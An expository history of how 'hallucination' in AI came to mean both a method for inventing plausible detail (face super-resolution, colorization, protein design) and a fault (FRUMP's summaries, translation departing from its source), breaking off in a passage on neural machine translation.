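# How "hallucination" in AI changed from a name for useful invented detail to a name for fabrication

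## Filling in missing detail, and the word's first uses in computing

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" has two conflicting technical meanings. Researchers who enhance images have long used the word for a method of deliberately adding plausible detail that a small or blurred picture lacks. Researchers who work on language use it for a fault. At first the fault was output that departed from the text a program had to translate or summarise; later it was a falsehood that a chatbot states as fact. Most people now know only the chatbot meaning. The explanation of how the word came to name both a method and a fault begins in the 1980s, decades before ChatGPT.

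Both meanings come from psychiatry, where a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as hearing a voice when nobody is there. In Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023), the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu describe it as a false sense impression that can lead to false beliefs. Image researchers kept the idea of content that did not come from the senses, while language researchers also worried that someone would take that content for real.

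### What a small image leaves out

Super-resolution is the task of estimating a high-resolution image from one or more low-resolution images of the same scene. A grey-scale digital image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel, so a portrait 12 pixels wide and 16 high holds 192 numbers. An enlargement to 96 by 128 needs 12,288. That is 64 unknown values for every known one, so a program enlarging the portrait has to invent detail.

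Suppose, for simplicity, that each pixel of the small portrait is the average of an 8-by-8 block in the sharp original. The small portrait then supplies 192 equations for 12,288 unknowns, which leaves 12,096 degrees of freedom undetermined. A mid-grey pixel might come from an evenly grey patch of cheek or from a dark eyelash crossing pale skin. Even if every pixel in a block had to be pure black or pure white, about 1.8 billion billion arrangements of that block would average to the same mid-grey, and there are 192 blocks. Nearly all the possible originals would look like static, but a great many would still look like faces, with different eyelids or with and without a scar, and all of them would shrink to exactly the same small portrait.

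Enlarging a picture by blending smoothly between neighbouring values leaves it blurred, because blending adds no fine detail. Extra photographs of the scene can help, since each may contain some new measurements. Otherwise the detail has to come from a prior, which is what a system assumes or has learned about likely outputs before it sees the input. Face hallucination is super-resolution with a prior about faces. The program puts a crisp eyelid where the input has a grey smudge because faces generally have eyelids there.

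Whether the eyelid is right is a separate question, and checking it requires a ground truth, the real image or fact to compare the output with. Researchers can shrink a sharp photograph, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. People who enlarge pictures in practice usually cannot make this comparison, because they have only the small version.

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, also fills in what is missing, but in text. It computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word) based on the words so far. The program picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of writing, so they serve the same purpose as a prior does for an image. Bergstrom and Ogbunu compare the process to a supercharged version of a phone's autocomplete, and give as an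 example the answer that Mars has a population of 2.5 billion. A question about a population is usually followed by a number, and the model produced one.

The reference is whatever an output is judged against. For an enlarged portrait, it is the face that was photographed. For text, it may be a source document or the world, and much of the later trouble with the word "hallucination" comes from people using different references without saying so. The first programs described with the word were far simpler than systems that enlarge portraits or generate text, and the earliest of them did not learn from data.

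### FRUMP and the "hallucination of matches"

Some AI researchers had the word in mind before anyone is known to have applied it to a program's output. In a memoir of his Sussex colleague Max Clowes, the philosopher Sloman (2001) recalls that Clowes, who worked on computer vision and died in 1981, used to defend the slogan "Perception is controlled hallucination". The idea was that viewers use what they know to supply much that the image does not contain. In one lecture Clowes showed a film still of two intertwined bodies, and to work out which hands belonged to whom, the audience had to fill in hidden arms from what they knew of anatomy. The attribution of the slogan rests on recollection, and Sloman did not find the phrase when he later searched the version of the lecture published in 1973. The slogan expressed a theory of how seeing works and did not name a technique or a defect.

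The defect came from FRUMP, the Fast Reading Understanding and Memory Program, which DeJong built at Yale and presented in *Skimming Stories in Real Time* (1979). FRUMP took news stories directly from the United Press International wire and printed summaries of one or two sentences. Its knowledge of the world was stored in 48 hand-written "sketchy scripts", each listing what tends to happen in one kind of situation, such as an earthquake, a kidnapping or a diplomatic meeting.

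FRUMP first chose a script for the story. One module, the Predictor, then used that script to generate constraints on what might come next, and a second module, the Substantiator, looked for evidence to satisfy them. The evidence could be words in the story or an inference from what the program had already established, and the Predictor received no information about which it was. FRUMP examined the text a little at a time, and only to verify a prediction, rather than analysing the whole text before interpreting it.

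Using predictions to interpret ambiguous words was sensible. "Fired" can mean shot, dismissed from a job or baked in a kiln, and grammar alone can't always show which is meant. When the program was using its script for fighting, it already predicted that somebody would shoot, so it chose that meaning. But relying on predictions could also lead it to produce a confident summary of events that the story didn't describe.

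DeJong reported FRUMP's failures as well as its successes. In March 1979 the wire carried a report of a bomb that went off in the Old City of Jerusalem at about the time the leaders of Egypt and Israel were signing a peace treaty in Washington. FRUMP had a script for agreements but none for terrorist bombings, so it summarized the article as Egypt and Israel agreeing to a treaty. This was true, and the article did mention it, but the main news was the bombing.

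FRUMP made a worse error on another story that month. Arab states had pledged money to help Idi Amin, the president of Uganda, fight off an invasion from Tanzania. FRUMP's vocabulary of about 1,100 words did not include "pledged", so the program chose its script for fighting, in which one side sends troops into the other's territory, and filled the blanks with names from the article. The summary read: "Idi Amin has sent troops into Tanzania." In the article, Tanzania was the invader, and Amin had vowed that his soldiers would not enter "one inch" of Tanzanian soil. After DeJong added the missing word, FRUMP chose its script for aid and reported that Arab nations had given Amin money, which was close, though they had only pledged it.

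On 5 April 1979 DeJong left FRUMP running on the news wire for 24 hours. Of the 368 items that arrived, it had a suitable script for 29 and processed 11 of those correctly. Many of the failures were harmless because the program skipped the story. The troublesome ones were what DeJong called false alarms, stories that FRUMP interpreted wrongly. He attributed seven of these to the lack of a suitable script, which led FRUMP to use a wrong one that matched well enough.

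The name for this kind of failure came from Tait's Cambridge doctoral dissertation of December 1982, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, which described his summariser, Scrabble, and criticised its predecessors. Tait called FRUMP's problem the "hallucination of matches". Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, an essay on the history of the term, quotes his explanation, which was that FRUMP in effect read into a story "a text which fits its expectations", whatever the story really said. DeJong's summary of the Amin story fits that description.

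Tait also objected to calling a system robust when it got a text completely wrong and gave no sign "that it has had difficulty processing the text". He thought such a program would probably do better to offer no analysis and report that it could not cope. Researchers now call this abstention, and it remains one of the main remedies offered for chatbots. So Tait, in the first known use of the word for a fault, was already making the point that a wrong answer does more harm when it looks just like a right one.

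Scrabble also relied on predictions, so Tait needed a way to notice when they no longer fit. *Topic Identification Techniques for Predictive Language Analysers*, Tait's conference paper from the same year, gives the rule. Scrabble loaded every bundle of predictions that a word in the text suggested, even if many were irrelevant. It then dropped any bundle that had missed more of the text's statements than it had predicted.

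Tait's example begins with Jack picking a can of tuna off the shelf. Tuna is food, so the program loads bundles for restaurants, supermarkets and kitchens. No prediction in the restaurant bundle matches the first sentence, so the program drops that bundle at once. Jack then puts the can in his basket, which fits a supermarket but not a kitchen. The program still keeps the kitchen bundle, which now has one success and one failure, and drops it when Jack pays. The whole analysis took 8.77 seconds on the IBM mainframe that Tait used, and less than one second of that was spent loading the two wrong bundles and testing their predictions.

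Scrabble also handled unexpected material differently from FRUMP, which looked in a story for what its script predicted and largely ignored the rest. Tait held that the unexpected material was likely to be the most important, so his program kept it almost unreduced in the summary. He reported that Scrabble was much less likely than some earlier systems to produce misleading summaries, and illustrated its performance on a number of short texts. This is weaker evidence than DeJong's one-day test on a live news wire, but the design is reasonable because a sentence that no script predicts may be a sign that the script is wrong.

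### Fingerprints from random input

Three years later Mjolsness, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, used the word for something he was trying to build. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (1986), a thesis submitted in September 1985, he set out to clean up images of fingerprints. Examiners and machines match prints by their minutiae, mostly the points where a ridge ends or branches. A complete print has between 50 and 150 of these, and about twelve are enough to establish a match. But sweat pores leave holes in the ridges, and stray marks bridge the valleys between them, so a raw image contains many more false endings and branches than real ones. This noise has to be removed before a computer can usefully look for minutiae.

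Mjolsness started from a kind of neural network that his adviser, the physicist John Hopfield, had described in 1982. Each unit in it has the value +1 or −1, and repeatedly resets itself according to the other units:

$$s_i' = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_j T_{ij}\,s_j - h_i\Big)$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, and $h_i$ is a threshold. With suitable connections, the network settles into a stable state. To store a pattern, one makes the connection between two units positive if the pattern gives them the same value and negative if it gives them opposite values. If the network then starts from a corrupted copy of the pattern, it tends to return to the clean one.

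That works for a fixed list of memories, but it does not carry over easily to pictures, because the network compares patterns position by position and has no natural way to handle one that has shifted sideways. A library of stored prints is also not much use for cleaning a new print. Mjolsness wanted a network whose stable states were clean fingerprint patterns in general.

He planned to do this in two stages. First he would design a network that turned random input into plausible, clean, fingerprint-like patterns, a stage he called "hallucination". Then he would modify the network so that, given a real, noisy print, it produced a clean pattern "nearby". He described the first stage as giving the network the right "vocabulary" of outputs and the second as refining the relation between input and output. In super-resolution terms, he built the prior first and planned to tie it to the evidence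 later.

The output of the first stage can hardly be called wrong. The input is random, so there is no real fingerprint to compare the output with, and the only test is whether it looks like one. The second stage starts from a real fingerprint, so it can make mistakes. Mjolsness pointed out that two genuine minutiae lying close together are easily confused with a bridge or a hole, so a network good at removing noise might remove them too.

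He only partly succeeded. Ridge width varies by a factor of 2.5 even within one print, and he produced a network that generated stripes of various widths. He also obtained an acceptable mapping from input to output for idealised one-dimensional slices through a print. On windows cut from real prints, the modified network performed part of the required computation, but he acknowledged that he had not achieved a satisfactory two-dimensional version, and this stage worked less well than hallucination.

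Tait's dissertation is almost three years older than Mjolsness's, so in the uses traced so far, the word named a fault in text before it named a method for images. Most histories leave this out. According to Pearson, the oldest commonly cited source is a 2000 conference presentation, "Hallucinating Faces", by Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade, and the linguist Ben Zimmer went back only as far as a 2015 blog post. An account that begins with either fingerprints or faces makes it look as if the word started as a respectable technical term and only later came to name a fault.

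The importance of Tait's being first is also easy to overstate. Neither he nor Mjolsness needed a predecessor, since the everyday word already suited a program that finds what is not there. Pearson could find no direct citation of Mjolsness even in the 1999 paper behind Baker and Kanade's presentation, although the paper's approach was similar. Baker and Kanade may well have coined the term independently.

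## Invention as a method: faces, colour and proteins

The image technique that made "hallucination" a respectable technical word began as a way to improve surveillance video. Security cameras cover wide areas from a distance, so the faces they record are often tiny. In *Hallucinating Faces* (1999), Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute described a program that learns from sharp portraits what faces look like, then uses that knowledge to enlarge a small face four to eight times in each direction. They wrote that the extra pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated", describing what the program was designed to do rather than admitting a flaw.

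### Borrowing detail from other faces

The conference version, Baker and Kanade's *Hallucinating Faces* (2000), gives the algorithm, which begins with an image pyramid, a stack of ever smaller copies of a picture. Each pixel in a copy is the average of a 2-by-2 block of pixels in the previous one. A training portrait measures 96 by 128 pixels at the bottom of its pyramid, level 0, and the next levels measure 48 by 64, 24 by 32 and 12 by 16. The pyramid of a 12-by-16 input picture starts at level 3, so enlarging the picture means estimating the missing level 0.

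At every pixel of every level, the program computes five numbers. Two measure how steeply the brightness changes across and down, and two measure how those rates change. The fifth, the Laplacian value, records the detail that disappears between this level and the next smaller one. The program lists these numbers with those of the pixel covering the same spot at each higher level. Baker and Kanade called this list the parent structure. It describes one spot on a face at several scales, so it can record, for example, a light-to-dark edge inside a generally dark region.

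For each pixel of the enlargement, the program then takes three steps:

1. It finds the input pixel that covers this position and reads off its parent structure.
2. It compares that list with the list at the same position in every training face, and picks the face with the closest match.
3. It copies the fine detail at that position from the bottom level of the chosen face.

The search compares only corresponding positions, so it never matches an eye with a mouth, but this requires the faces to be aligned. All the pixels beneath one input pixel share the same parent structure, so they take their detail from the same training face. The neighbouring block may use a different one. An enlargement from 12 by 16 pixels can therefore combine detail from as many as 192 pictures.

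The program uses the copied gradients, which are the changes in brightness from one pixel to the next. A gradient can place an edge where an eyelid should be and leave the brightness of the surrounding skin to the input. But gradients from different faces may not fit together, and they may not fit the input either. The last step is to look for the picture that fits everything as well as possible, by minimising

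$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\eta^2}\sum_{m,n}\Big[G_k(m,n)-\sum_{p,q}W(m,n,p,q)\,G_0(p,q)\Big]^2+\frac{1}{2\sigma_\nabla^2}\sum_{m,n}\Big(\big[H_0(m,n)-\bar H_0(m,n)\big]^2+\big[V_0(m,n)-\bar V_0(m,n)\big]^2\Big)$$

- $G_k$ is the input, at level $k$ of the pyramid, and $G_0$ is the candidate enlargement, whose pixels the program adjusts.
- $W$ is the share that each pixel of the candidate contributes to an input pixel. In an eightfold enlargement, it is 1/64 for each of the 64 pixels that the input pixel covers and zero for the rest.
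- $H_0$ and $V_0$ are the candidate's horizontal and vertical gradients, and $\bar H_0$ and $\bar V_0$ are the ones copied from the training faces.
- $\sigma_\eta$ is the amount of noise the program expects in the input, and $\sigma_\nabla$ is the amount of error it expects in the copied gradients.

The first sum is small when the candidate, once shrunk, reproduces the input. The second is small when the candidate has the detail that the program predicted from the training faces. The two $\sigma$ values set how much each sum counts. If $\sigma_\nabla$ is very large, the predicted detail has little effect. If $\sigma_\eta$ is very large, the program produces a face almost regardless of the input, much as FRUMP produced an invasion from a story about financial aid.

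The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The most probable original is the one that maximises the product of its prior probability and the probability of the input given that original. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, and assuming bell-shaped errors turns each part into a sum of squares. The result has a single minimum, which the program reaches by repeatedly adjusting its estimate to reduce the total.

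A prior should not depend on the input, but the program used the input to choose these gradients. Baker and Kanade answered that the search in effect sorts all possible inputs into subclasses, so the program can use the prior for the subclass that the input belongs to.

### How well it worked

Baker and Kanade used 596 frontal photographs of 278 people (92 women and 186 men) from FERET, a collection made for face-recognition research. They marked the centres of the eyes and the tip of the nose in each photograph by hand, then warped the picture so that these points fell in standard places. For the test, they shrank 100 of the photographs, each of a different person, and enlarged them again, leaving the picture being tested out of the training set.

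They compared the results with cubic B-spline interpolation, which fits a smooth surface through the known brightness values without using knowledge of faces. They measured the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical difference in grey levels between a pixel of the enlargement and the same pixel of the original photograph. Hallucination had the lower average error in fourfold enlargements from 24 by 32 pixels, and its error fell as the training set grew. With about 5,000 training samples, which included slightly shifted copies of the photographs, hallucination did at least as well as interpolation on almost all of the 100 faces.

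The best evidence for the method is that the hallucinated faces looked sharper and were also closer to the originals, even though blurring was supposed to preserve accuracy. But that closeness is an average over 12,288 pixels, so it doesn't establish that any particular detail, such as an eyelid, is right.

The advantage depended on the input being a face. On random images the two methods performed about equally, and on 50 miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, hallucination did worse than interpolation. Baker and Kanade presented this as proof that the program had learned about faces "and only faces". Given a picture of a tree, the program still searched its portraits for the closest match and copied from it. Like FRUMP, it had no way to report that it could not handle an input.

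Random noise with a standard deviation of up to about 4 to 8 grey levels barely changed performance, but performance fell quickly at 16.

The most ambitious test used three versions of a 12-by-16-pixel face, each shifted by a fraction of a pixel, as successive video frames might be. The program combined them into one portrait of 96 by 128 pixels. Baker and Kanade judged the results by eye and called them a huge improvement on earlier methods. They pointed out that the program had recovered the eyebrows and lips "even though there is little evidence for them in the input". Tait had criticised FRUMP for similar behaviour.

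They acknowledged that they had used only good photographs, which they had aligned by hand, and had not yet tried footage from a real surveillance camera. They also had not had time to test whether the enlargements improved face recognition.

Baker and Kanade conceded, "No new information has been added during resolution enhancement." The program always turns the same input into the same output, so if two people's small portraits are identical, their enlargements will be too. In theory, a face-recognition program could do just as well with the small picture. They argued for enlarging it anyway because researchers could then develop recognition programs without worrying about low resolution, and because people would find the larger picture useful. Someone asked whether they had seen the person before would be "much more confident in their response" when shown the large version.

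They tested neither claim, and the second only partly favours the method. Some of the extra confidence may be justified, because people are bad at reading a face from 192 grey squares and may do better when they see the same evidence in a familiar form. But some of it may come from details, such as eyelashes, that belong to other people's faces, and a witness or police officer can't tell from the enlargement which details those are.

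Baker and Kanade also saw that their method was a kind of recognition. At each spot in the input, the program finds the training face that looks most similar and uses that match to enlarge the image. A program could instead match the whole face at once, by identifying the person and returning a sharp photograph of them from a database. In their view, the two approaches differ mainly in scale. If the second program identified the wrong person, it would return a sharp photograph of somebody else.

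### Why more photographs stop helping

Super-resolution programs of the time mostly relied on reconstruction constraints, which require that the enlargement, once shifted and shrunk, reproduce each input picture. Each extra picture adds constraints that could supply some of the missing information. But in *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them*, Baker and Kanade (2000) derived a series of results showing that these constraints supply far less useful information as the magnification grows.

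Suppose, for example, that the picture we want has alternating light and dark stripes, each one pixel wide, and that each camera pixel covers an 8-by-8 block of the picture's pixels. Wherever the block falls, it contains equal amounts of light and dark, so the camera records plain grey. Shifting the camera slightly gives the same grey, so no number of photographs will reveal the stripes.

Most patterns do not cancel completely, but little of their contrast survives. If the brightness alternates at nearly every pixel both across and down, roughly 1/64 of the contrast remains. A pattern that rises and falls by 50 grey levels then changes the camera's reading by less than one level, and an ordinary digital image stores only whole levels. At sixteenfold magnification, the fraction is about 1/256. Averaging many photographs reduces random noise, but only in proportion to the square root of their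 number, so each doubling of the magnification requires about sixteen times as many photographs.

The photographs still leave some detail undetermined, and the usual way to fill it in was with a smoothness prior, which favours pictures without abrupt changes and so adds as little as possible. In the longer journal version, Baker and Kanade (2002) reported that at large enough magnifications any smoothness prior gives a blurred result, however many input images there are.

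They got round this by bringing in information from elsewhere, recognising local features in the input and enhancing each one appropriately. They called the result "a hallucination or recogstruction algorithm". The second name, a blend of "recognition" and "reconstruction", is more accurate because it covers both parts of the method, but it never caught on. The first name may also have seemed odd initially, since Baker and Kanade (2001) put "hallucination" in quotation marks in the abstract of a workshop paper, *Super-Resolution*.

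The 2002 paper reports lower errors than existing reconstruction methods, both for frontal faces and for printed Roman text. In text, the program has to turn a smudge that could be a "c" or an "e" into one or the other, and the letter looks crisp even if the choice is wrong. The program guessed well about detail the camera had not captured, but it did not remove the limit on what the camera could measure.

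### A valid face, and someone else's features

Baker and Kanade's portraits were noisy in places, and because the program treated each spot separately, nothing made the two eyes match. Liu, Shum and Freeman (2007) tried to fix this in *Face Hallucination*. They wanted the result to shrink back to something close to the input, to have the coherent overall structure of a human face, and to have realistic detail specific to that face.

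Their program first builds a smooth, general face out of eigenfaces, which are patterns of light and dark that capture the main ways the training faces differ from their average. One pattern may change the side lighting, while another mixes sex, race and illumination. Adding these patterns to the average face in the right proportions gives a rough likeness of the input. The program then adds texture in small patches. For each patch, it finds the 20 closest candidates in the training set and looks for a combination in which neighbouring patches agree where they overlap. Liu and his colleagues trained it on 4,430 faces and tested it on 46 others, which it enlarged from 24 by 32 pixels to 96 by 128.

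They also compared a hard and a soft constraint. The hard constraint requires the general face from the first stage to match the input exactly when shrunk. The soft constraint allows some difference, on the assumption that the input contains noise. It gave crisper eyes and teeth but pulled every face towards the average. One person in a test photograph wore glasses, which the training set did not include. The soft constraint pushed that face towards an ordinary one, while the hard constraint kept the unusual information but produced visible flaws. Liu and colleagues concluded that the soft constraint "beautifies" a face, whereas the hard constraint "faithfully reproduces facial details".

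The hard constraint also produced images closer to the original photographs. Its average peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher means less error, was 27.40 decibels, against 26.81 for the soft version and 26.42 for a method resembling Baker and Kanade's. The researchers thought it debatable which of their two versions looked better. Others later showed that such a conflict between accuracy and realism is to some extent unavoidable.

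According to the caption to the paper's first example, the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and teeth all differ from those in the true photograph, yet "perceptually we see it as a valid face image". That would be good enough for filling out a crowd scene in a film. But the paper also recommends the technique for surveillance, where facial details may be crucial for identification, and for recalling forgotten classmates from a small, blurred class photograph. People want a particular face in those uses, and a valid one with different eyes and teeth could mislead them.

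Liu and colleagues also used the program to create faces of people who don't exist. They generated random small portraits and had the program enlarge them, which produced men and women of various appearances. They pointed out that enlarging a face and inventing one differ only in degree. A single-pixel input gives only the average brightness, so enlarging it amounts to inventing a random face, while an input of 96 by 128 pixels needs no hallucination. Mjolsness had worked on both tasks with fingerprints, first generating prints from random input and then trying to tie them to real ones.

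### Colour, and examples that nobody sees

Invention is even more obvious in the colouring of old photographs. In *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016), Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and Alexei Efros described their aim as hallucinating a plausible colour version of a black-and-white picture. Grass and sky are fairly predictable, but a grey jumper could be almost any colour. A program that minimises its average error will produce a colour in the middle of the possibilities, usually a dull brown. Zhang and his colleagues therefore had a neural network estimate the probability of each of 313 colours at every point. They also gave rare, vivid colours extra weight in training.

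"Colorful Image Colorization" aimed for plausible colours, not necessarily the true ones, so a red jumper that came out a convincing blue counted as a success. In the main test, people saw a real photograph and a recoloured one and had to say which was the fake. They were fooled 32 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean they could not tell the two apart.

By then some image researchers had made this difference in aims part of their definitions. *Patch-Based Image Hallucination for Super Resolution with Detail Reconstruction from Similar Sample Images* (2018) reserves "super-resolution" for attempts to recover the true detail that a sharper photograph would have contained. It uses "image hallucination" for its own method, which inserts new, plausible detail taken from sample images. By these definitions, Baker and Kanade had done both, since they called their pixels hallucinated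 and then measured how far they were from the true values. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of the word's many senses, describes hallucination in this early image work as "a valuable asset".

Hallucinated data can be useful even if nobody looks at it. In *Low-shot Visual Recognition by Shrinking and Hallucinating Features* (2017), Bharath Hariharan and Ross Girshick wanted to train a program to recognise a new kind of object from a single picture. Such programs turn each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and use them to sort the pictures. A single example doesn't show how much the features of that kind of object normally vary.

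Hariharan and Girshick borrowed the variation from better-known categories. If the program has been trained on many pictures of one bird, it can learn how the features change between the bird on a branch and the bird against the sky. It can then apply a similar change to its single example of a different bird and add the result to the training data. Together with a change in how the program learned its features, this made it 2.3 times as accurate at recognising new categories from one example. The invented examples did not have to correspond to any real bird, as long as they improved the program's accuracy on real pictures.

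### Proteins from random sequences

The most successful use of hallucination as a method came from biology. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape that determines what it does. *Protein engineering*, by Tatsumi-Koga and Koga, puts the number of possible chains of 100 amino acids at about $10^{130}$, only a tiny fraction of which have arisen through evolution.

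David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington (not the Baker of *Hallucinating Faces*), was designing proteins well before anyone applied the word "hallucination" to them. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins' secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024), his group first drew a shape that did not exist in nature. Their program Rosetta then proposed a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it, using fragments of known proteins and calculations of their energy. The group put the corresponding gene into bacteria, had them make the protein, and determined its structure with X-rays. The protein, Top7, had 93 amino acids and almost exactly the intended shape. Baker published the result in 2003.

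In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (2021), Ivan Anishchenko, Baker and their colleagues did without the drawing. They used a neural network called trRosetta, which predicts how far apart each pair of amino acids in a chain will be once the chain has folded. Its predictions are usually definite for a natural protein, but for a random sequence it gives every pair a wide spread of possible distances, because there is no particular shape to predict.

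The group started from random sequences and made them less random. The procedure changes an amino acid, runs the network again and checks whether the predictions have become more definite. It keeps changes that help, and sometimes one that doesn't, so that the search does not get stuck. After many rounds, the blur has turned into a clear prediction of a folded protein. *Mega-scale experimental analysis of protein folding stability in biology and design*, which used a version of the procedure to design small proteins, gives the quantity to maximise as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted distances and background ones. For the distances, one can write it as

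$$D=\sum_{i<j}\sum_{d}p_{ij}(d)\,\ln\frac{p_{ij}(d)}{q_{ij}(d)}$$

Here $p_{ij}(d)$ is the predicted probability that amino acids $i$ and $j$ end up a distance $d$ apart, and $q_{ij}(d)$ is the background probability, estimated without knowing the sequence. If the two are the same, the sum is zero. If there are four possible distances, each with a background probability of 25 per cent, a prediction that puts 97 per cent on one and 1 per cent on each of the others adds about 1.22.

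The idea came from DeepDream, a Google program that repeatedly altered pictures so that a network trained to recognise objects detected more of them. The changes filled clouds and trees with animal faces. The New York Times' *How Hallucinatory A.I. Helps Science Dream Up Big Breakthroughs* (2024) quotes the protein paper's comparison with computer-generated cats, which are "clearly recognizable as cats" but are not copies of any real cat.

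The score measures only the network's confidence in its prediction, and a confident prediction can be wrong. A search that raises the score over thousands of steps might well find a sequence that scores highly because of some quirk of the network but would never fold in water. Computation alone could not rule this out, so the group ordered genes for 129 of its designs and put them into bacteria.

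Accounts of the results differ. The New York Times reported that the bacteria "churned out 129 new kinds of proteins". *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*, a review of protein design for the food industry, reports that 62 of the 129 were soluble and had the predicted type of structure, with an average melting temperature above 70 °C. The summary in Anishchenko and colleagues' own paper uses stricter criteria, counting 27 proteins that stayed as single, uniform molecules and whose interaction with polarised light matched the design. The group determined the full three-dimensional structures of three proteins, two with X-rays and one with nuclear magnetic resonance, and all three closely matched the predictions.

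So about one design in five passed the stricter test. That rate would be dreadful for a chatbot answering questions, but it was remarkable for a search that began with random letters, because failures wasted only laboratory time and no one had to believe in a protein before seeing the measurements. The three full structures are the strongest evidence, since they can be used to check the position of nearly every part of the molecule. The count of 62 is weaker evidence, because a protein can dissolve and have roughly the right mix of coils and sheets but still fold differently from the design.

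### Better designs and more tests

The original method gave users little control over the proteins it produced, which is a problem for anyone who needs a protein to do a particular job. *Scaffolding protein functional sites using deep learning* describes two remedies. "Constrained hallucination" searches for a sequence whose predicted structure contains a chosen working part, such as the site where an enzyme acts. "Inpainting", a term from image editing for filling a hole in a picture, starts from the working part and fills in the rest of the protein in one pass.

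*De novo design of luciferases using deep learning* designed luciferases, enzymes that produce light, by starting from 2,000 natural sequences instead of random ones. It combined the network's confidence with a second score that kept the search close to the typical shape of their protein family.

*Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (Wicky, Milles and colleagues, 2022) also provided better physical evidence. The researchers specified only the number of identical chains in an assembly and the length of each chain. X-ray structures of seven designs had a median deviation of 0.6 ångströms from the computer models, less than half the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. Electron microscopy confirmed three much larger rings, with up to 1,550 amino acids. All ten structures differed considerably from any solved before, so the network had not simply reproduced something from its training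 data.

Some of the reported gains are less conclusive. *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets* states that about 74 per cent of some 28,000 hallucinated designs had scores predictive of folding. An earlier method based on Rosetta had managed 0.39 per cent on a problem that was supposed to be easier. The new method therefore saves a lot of computing effort, but the scores came from other prediction programs. The figure counts promising candidates, and only those tested in the laboratory provide much evidence about real proteins. Laboratories have been scaling up such testing. *Stable de novo protein design via joint conformational landscape and sequence optimization* reports stability measurements for 20,668 sequences from four design models.

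Diffusion has since become a strong competitor to hallucination in protein design. The technique, which is also behind many image generators, starts from noise and removes it step by step until a picture or a protein remains. David Baker told The New York Times that it was better than hallucination at producing new designs: "It's much faster and the success rate is higher." A diffusion program invents proteins just as freely, but Baker did not call that hallucination. He used the word for a particular procedure, which by 2024 was the older of the two.

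### The word the Nobel committee left out

Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. The press soon connected the prize with the trouble people were having with chatbots. Smith (2024), in *Scientist says the one thing everyone hates about AI is ultimately what...* in Fortune, credited hallucinations with helping him win. The prize committee didn't use the word. Its news release referred to "one imaginative protein creation after another", and The New York Times found no mention of AI hallucinations in the committee's detailed review of Baker's work. The newspaper suggested that parts of the scientific establishment had come to consider the term unmentionable. It noted that a White House report on trust in AI research, from July 2024, had mentioned hallucinations only as something to reduce.

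A simpler explanation than embarrassment is that the committee was honouring Baker's earlier work and had little reason to name one later technique. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account of the prize centres its description of his work on Top7 and Rosetta, and Top7 was 18 years older than the hallucination paper. That description mentions newer AI models only briefly, when Baker adds one to Rosetta after seeing what they could do in 2020. Embarrassment may still have played a part, but the committee did not explain its choice of words, so the newspaper's reading remains a guess.

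Baker kept the word in the titles of further papers in 2022 and 2023. Other scientists who rely on the same kind of invention avoid the word. Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, told The New York Times that she dislikes the term, and her team left it out of a paper on a new catheter. The team's AI model had generated many thousands of possible shapes and picked the most effective. The catheter's inner wall has sawtooth-like spikes that stop bacteria from swimming up the tube and infecting the patient. Anandkumar said that such designs need to be tested.

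## Hallucination as departure from a source: translation, captions and summaries

Protein designers can invent freely because a laboratory test comes afterwards. In translation, the original sentence already determines what the output should mean, so an added detail is a mistake even if it reads well. The same is largely true of photo captions and news summaries, although summaries are less clear-cut. Researchers who build programs for these tasks came to call an output hallucinated when its source does not support it.

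Such an output lacks faithfulness, which means agreement with the source. Factuality means agreement with the world, regardless of the source. The two usually go together, but a faithful summary of a mistaken article is false, and a program may add something that is not in the article but happens to be true.

### Scattered uses before 2017

After Tait's 1982 dissertation, the next use of "hallucination" for a fault in language processing that histories of the term tend to cite is in 2008 work by Yonggang Deng and William Byrne on statistical machine translation. These systems learned from large collections of translated text which phrases tend to correspond, then combined those phrases into new translations.

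In 2015 the computer-vision researchers Saurabh Gupta and Jitendra Malik reported hallucinations in programs that had to identify from a photograph who was doing what, and to which object. So even within image research, some people used the word for an error while others used it for enhancing faces.

The same year, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, used the word in a blog post about a neural network that generated text one character at a time. The network had produced a link to a web page that did not exist, and Karpathy wrote that it had "hallucinated" the address. The link was wrong because it led nowhere, whereas the errors in the other cases were departures from a source. Karpathy's network was not translating or summarising anything, so his use of the word is an early example of something close to the chatbot sense.

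The word appeared again in April 2017 on Language Log, a blog written by linguists, in connection with Google Translate's odd output for repeated characters. One example was the Japanese fragment ュース, which ends the words for both "news" and "juice". The first translations were "Juice" and "News", both fair guesses. With more repetitions, Google Translate produced a long "Hooooo" and eventually whole English sentences that corresponded to nothing in the input, such as "It is a good thing to see and do."

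### Fluent translations of something else

Google had by then begun replacing statistical translation with neural networks. A neural translation system encodes the source sentence as numbers, then produces the translation piece by piece. Each piece depends on both the source and the words produced so far, so the part of the system that writes the translation works much like a language model. If the source has too little influence, the system can still produce a fluent sentence.

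In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) showed how this happens when a system is given an unfamiliar kind of text. They trained statistical and neural systems to translate German into English using five separate collections: laws, medical documents, software manuals, the Koran and film subtitles. They then tested every system on every collection. They scored the translations with BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one and runs from 0 to 100. Of the systems trained on medical documents, the statistical one scored 10.2 on legal texts and the neural one scored 3.9.

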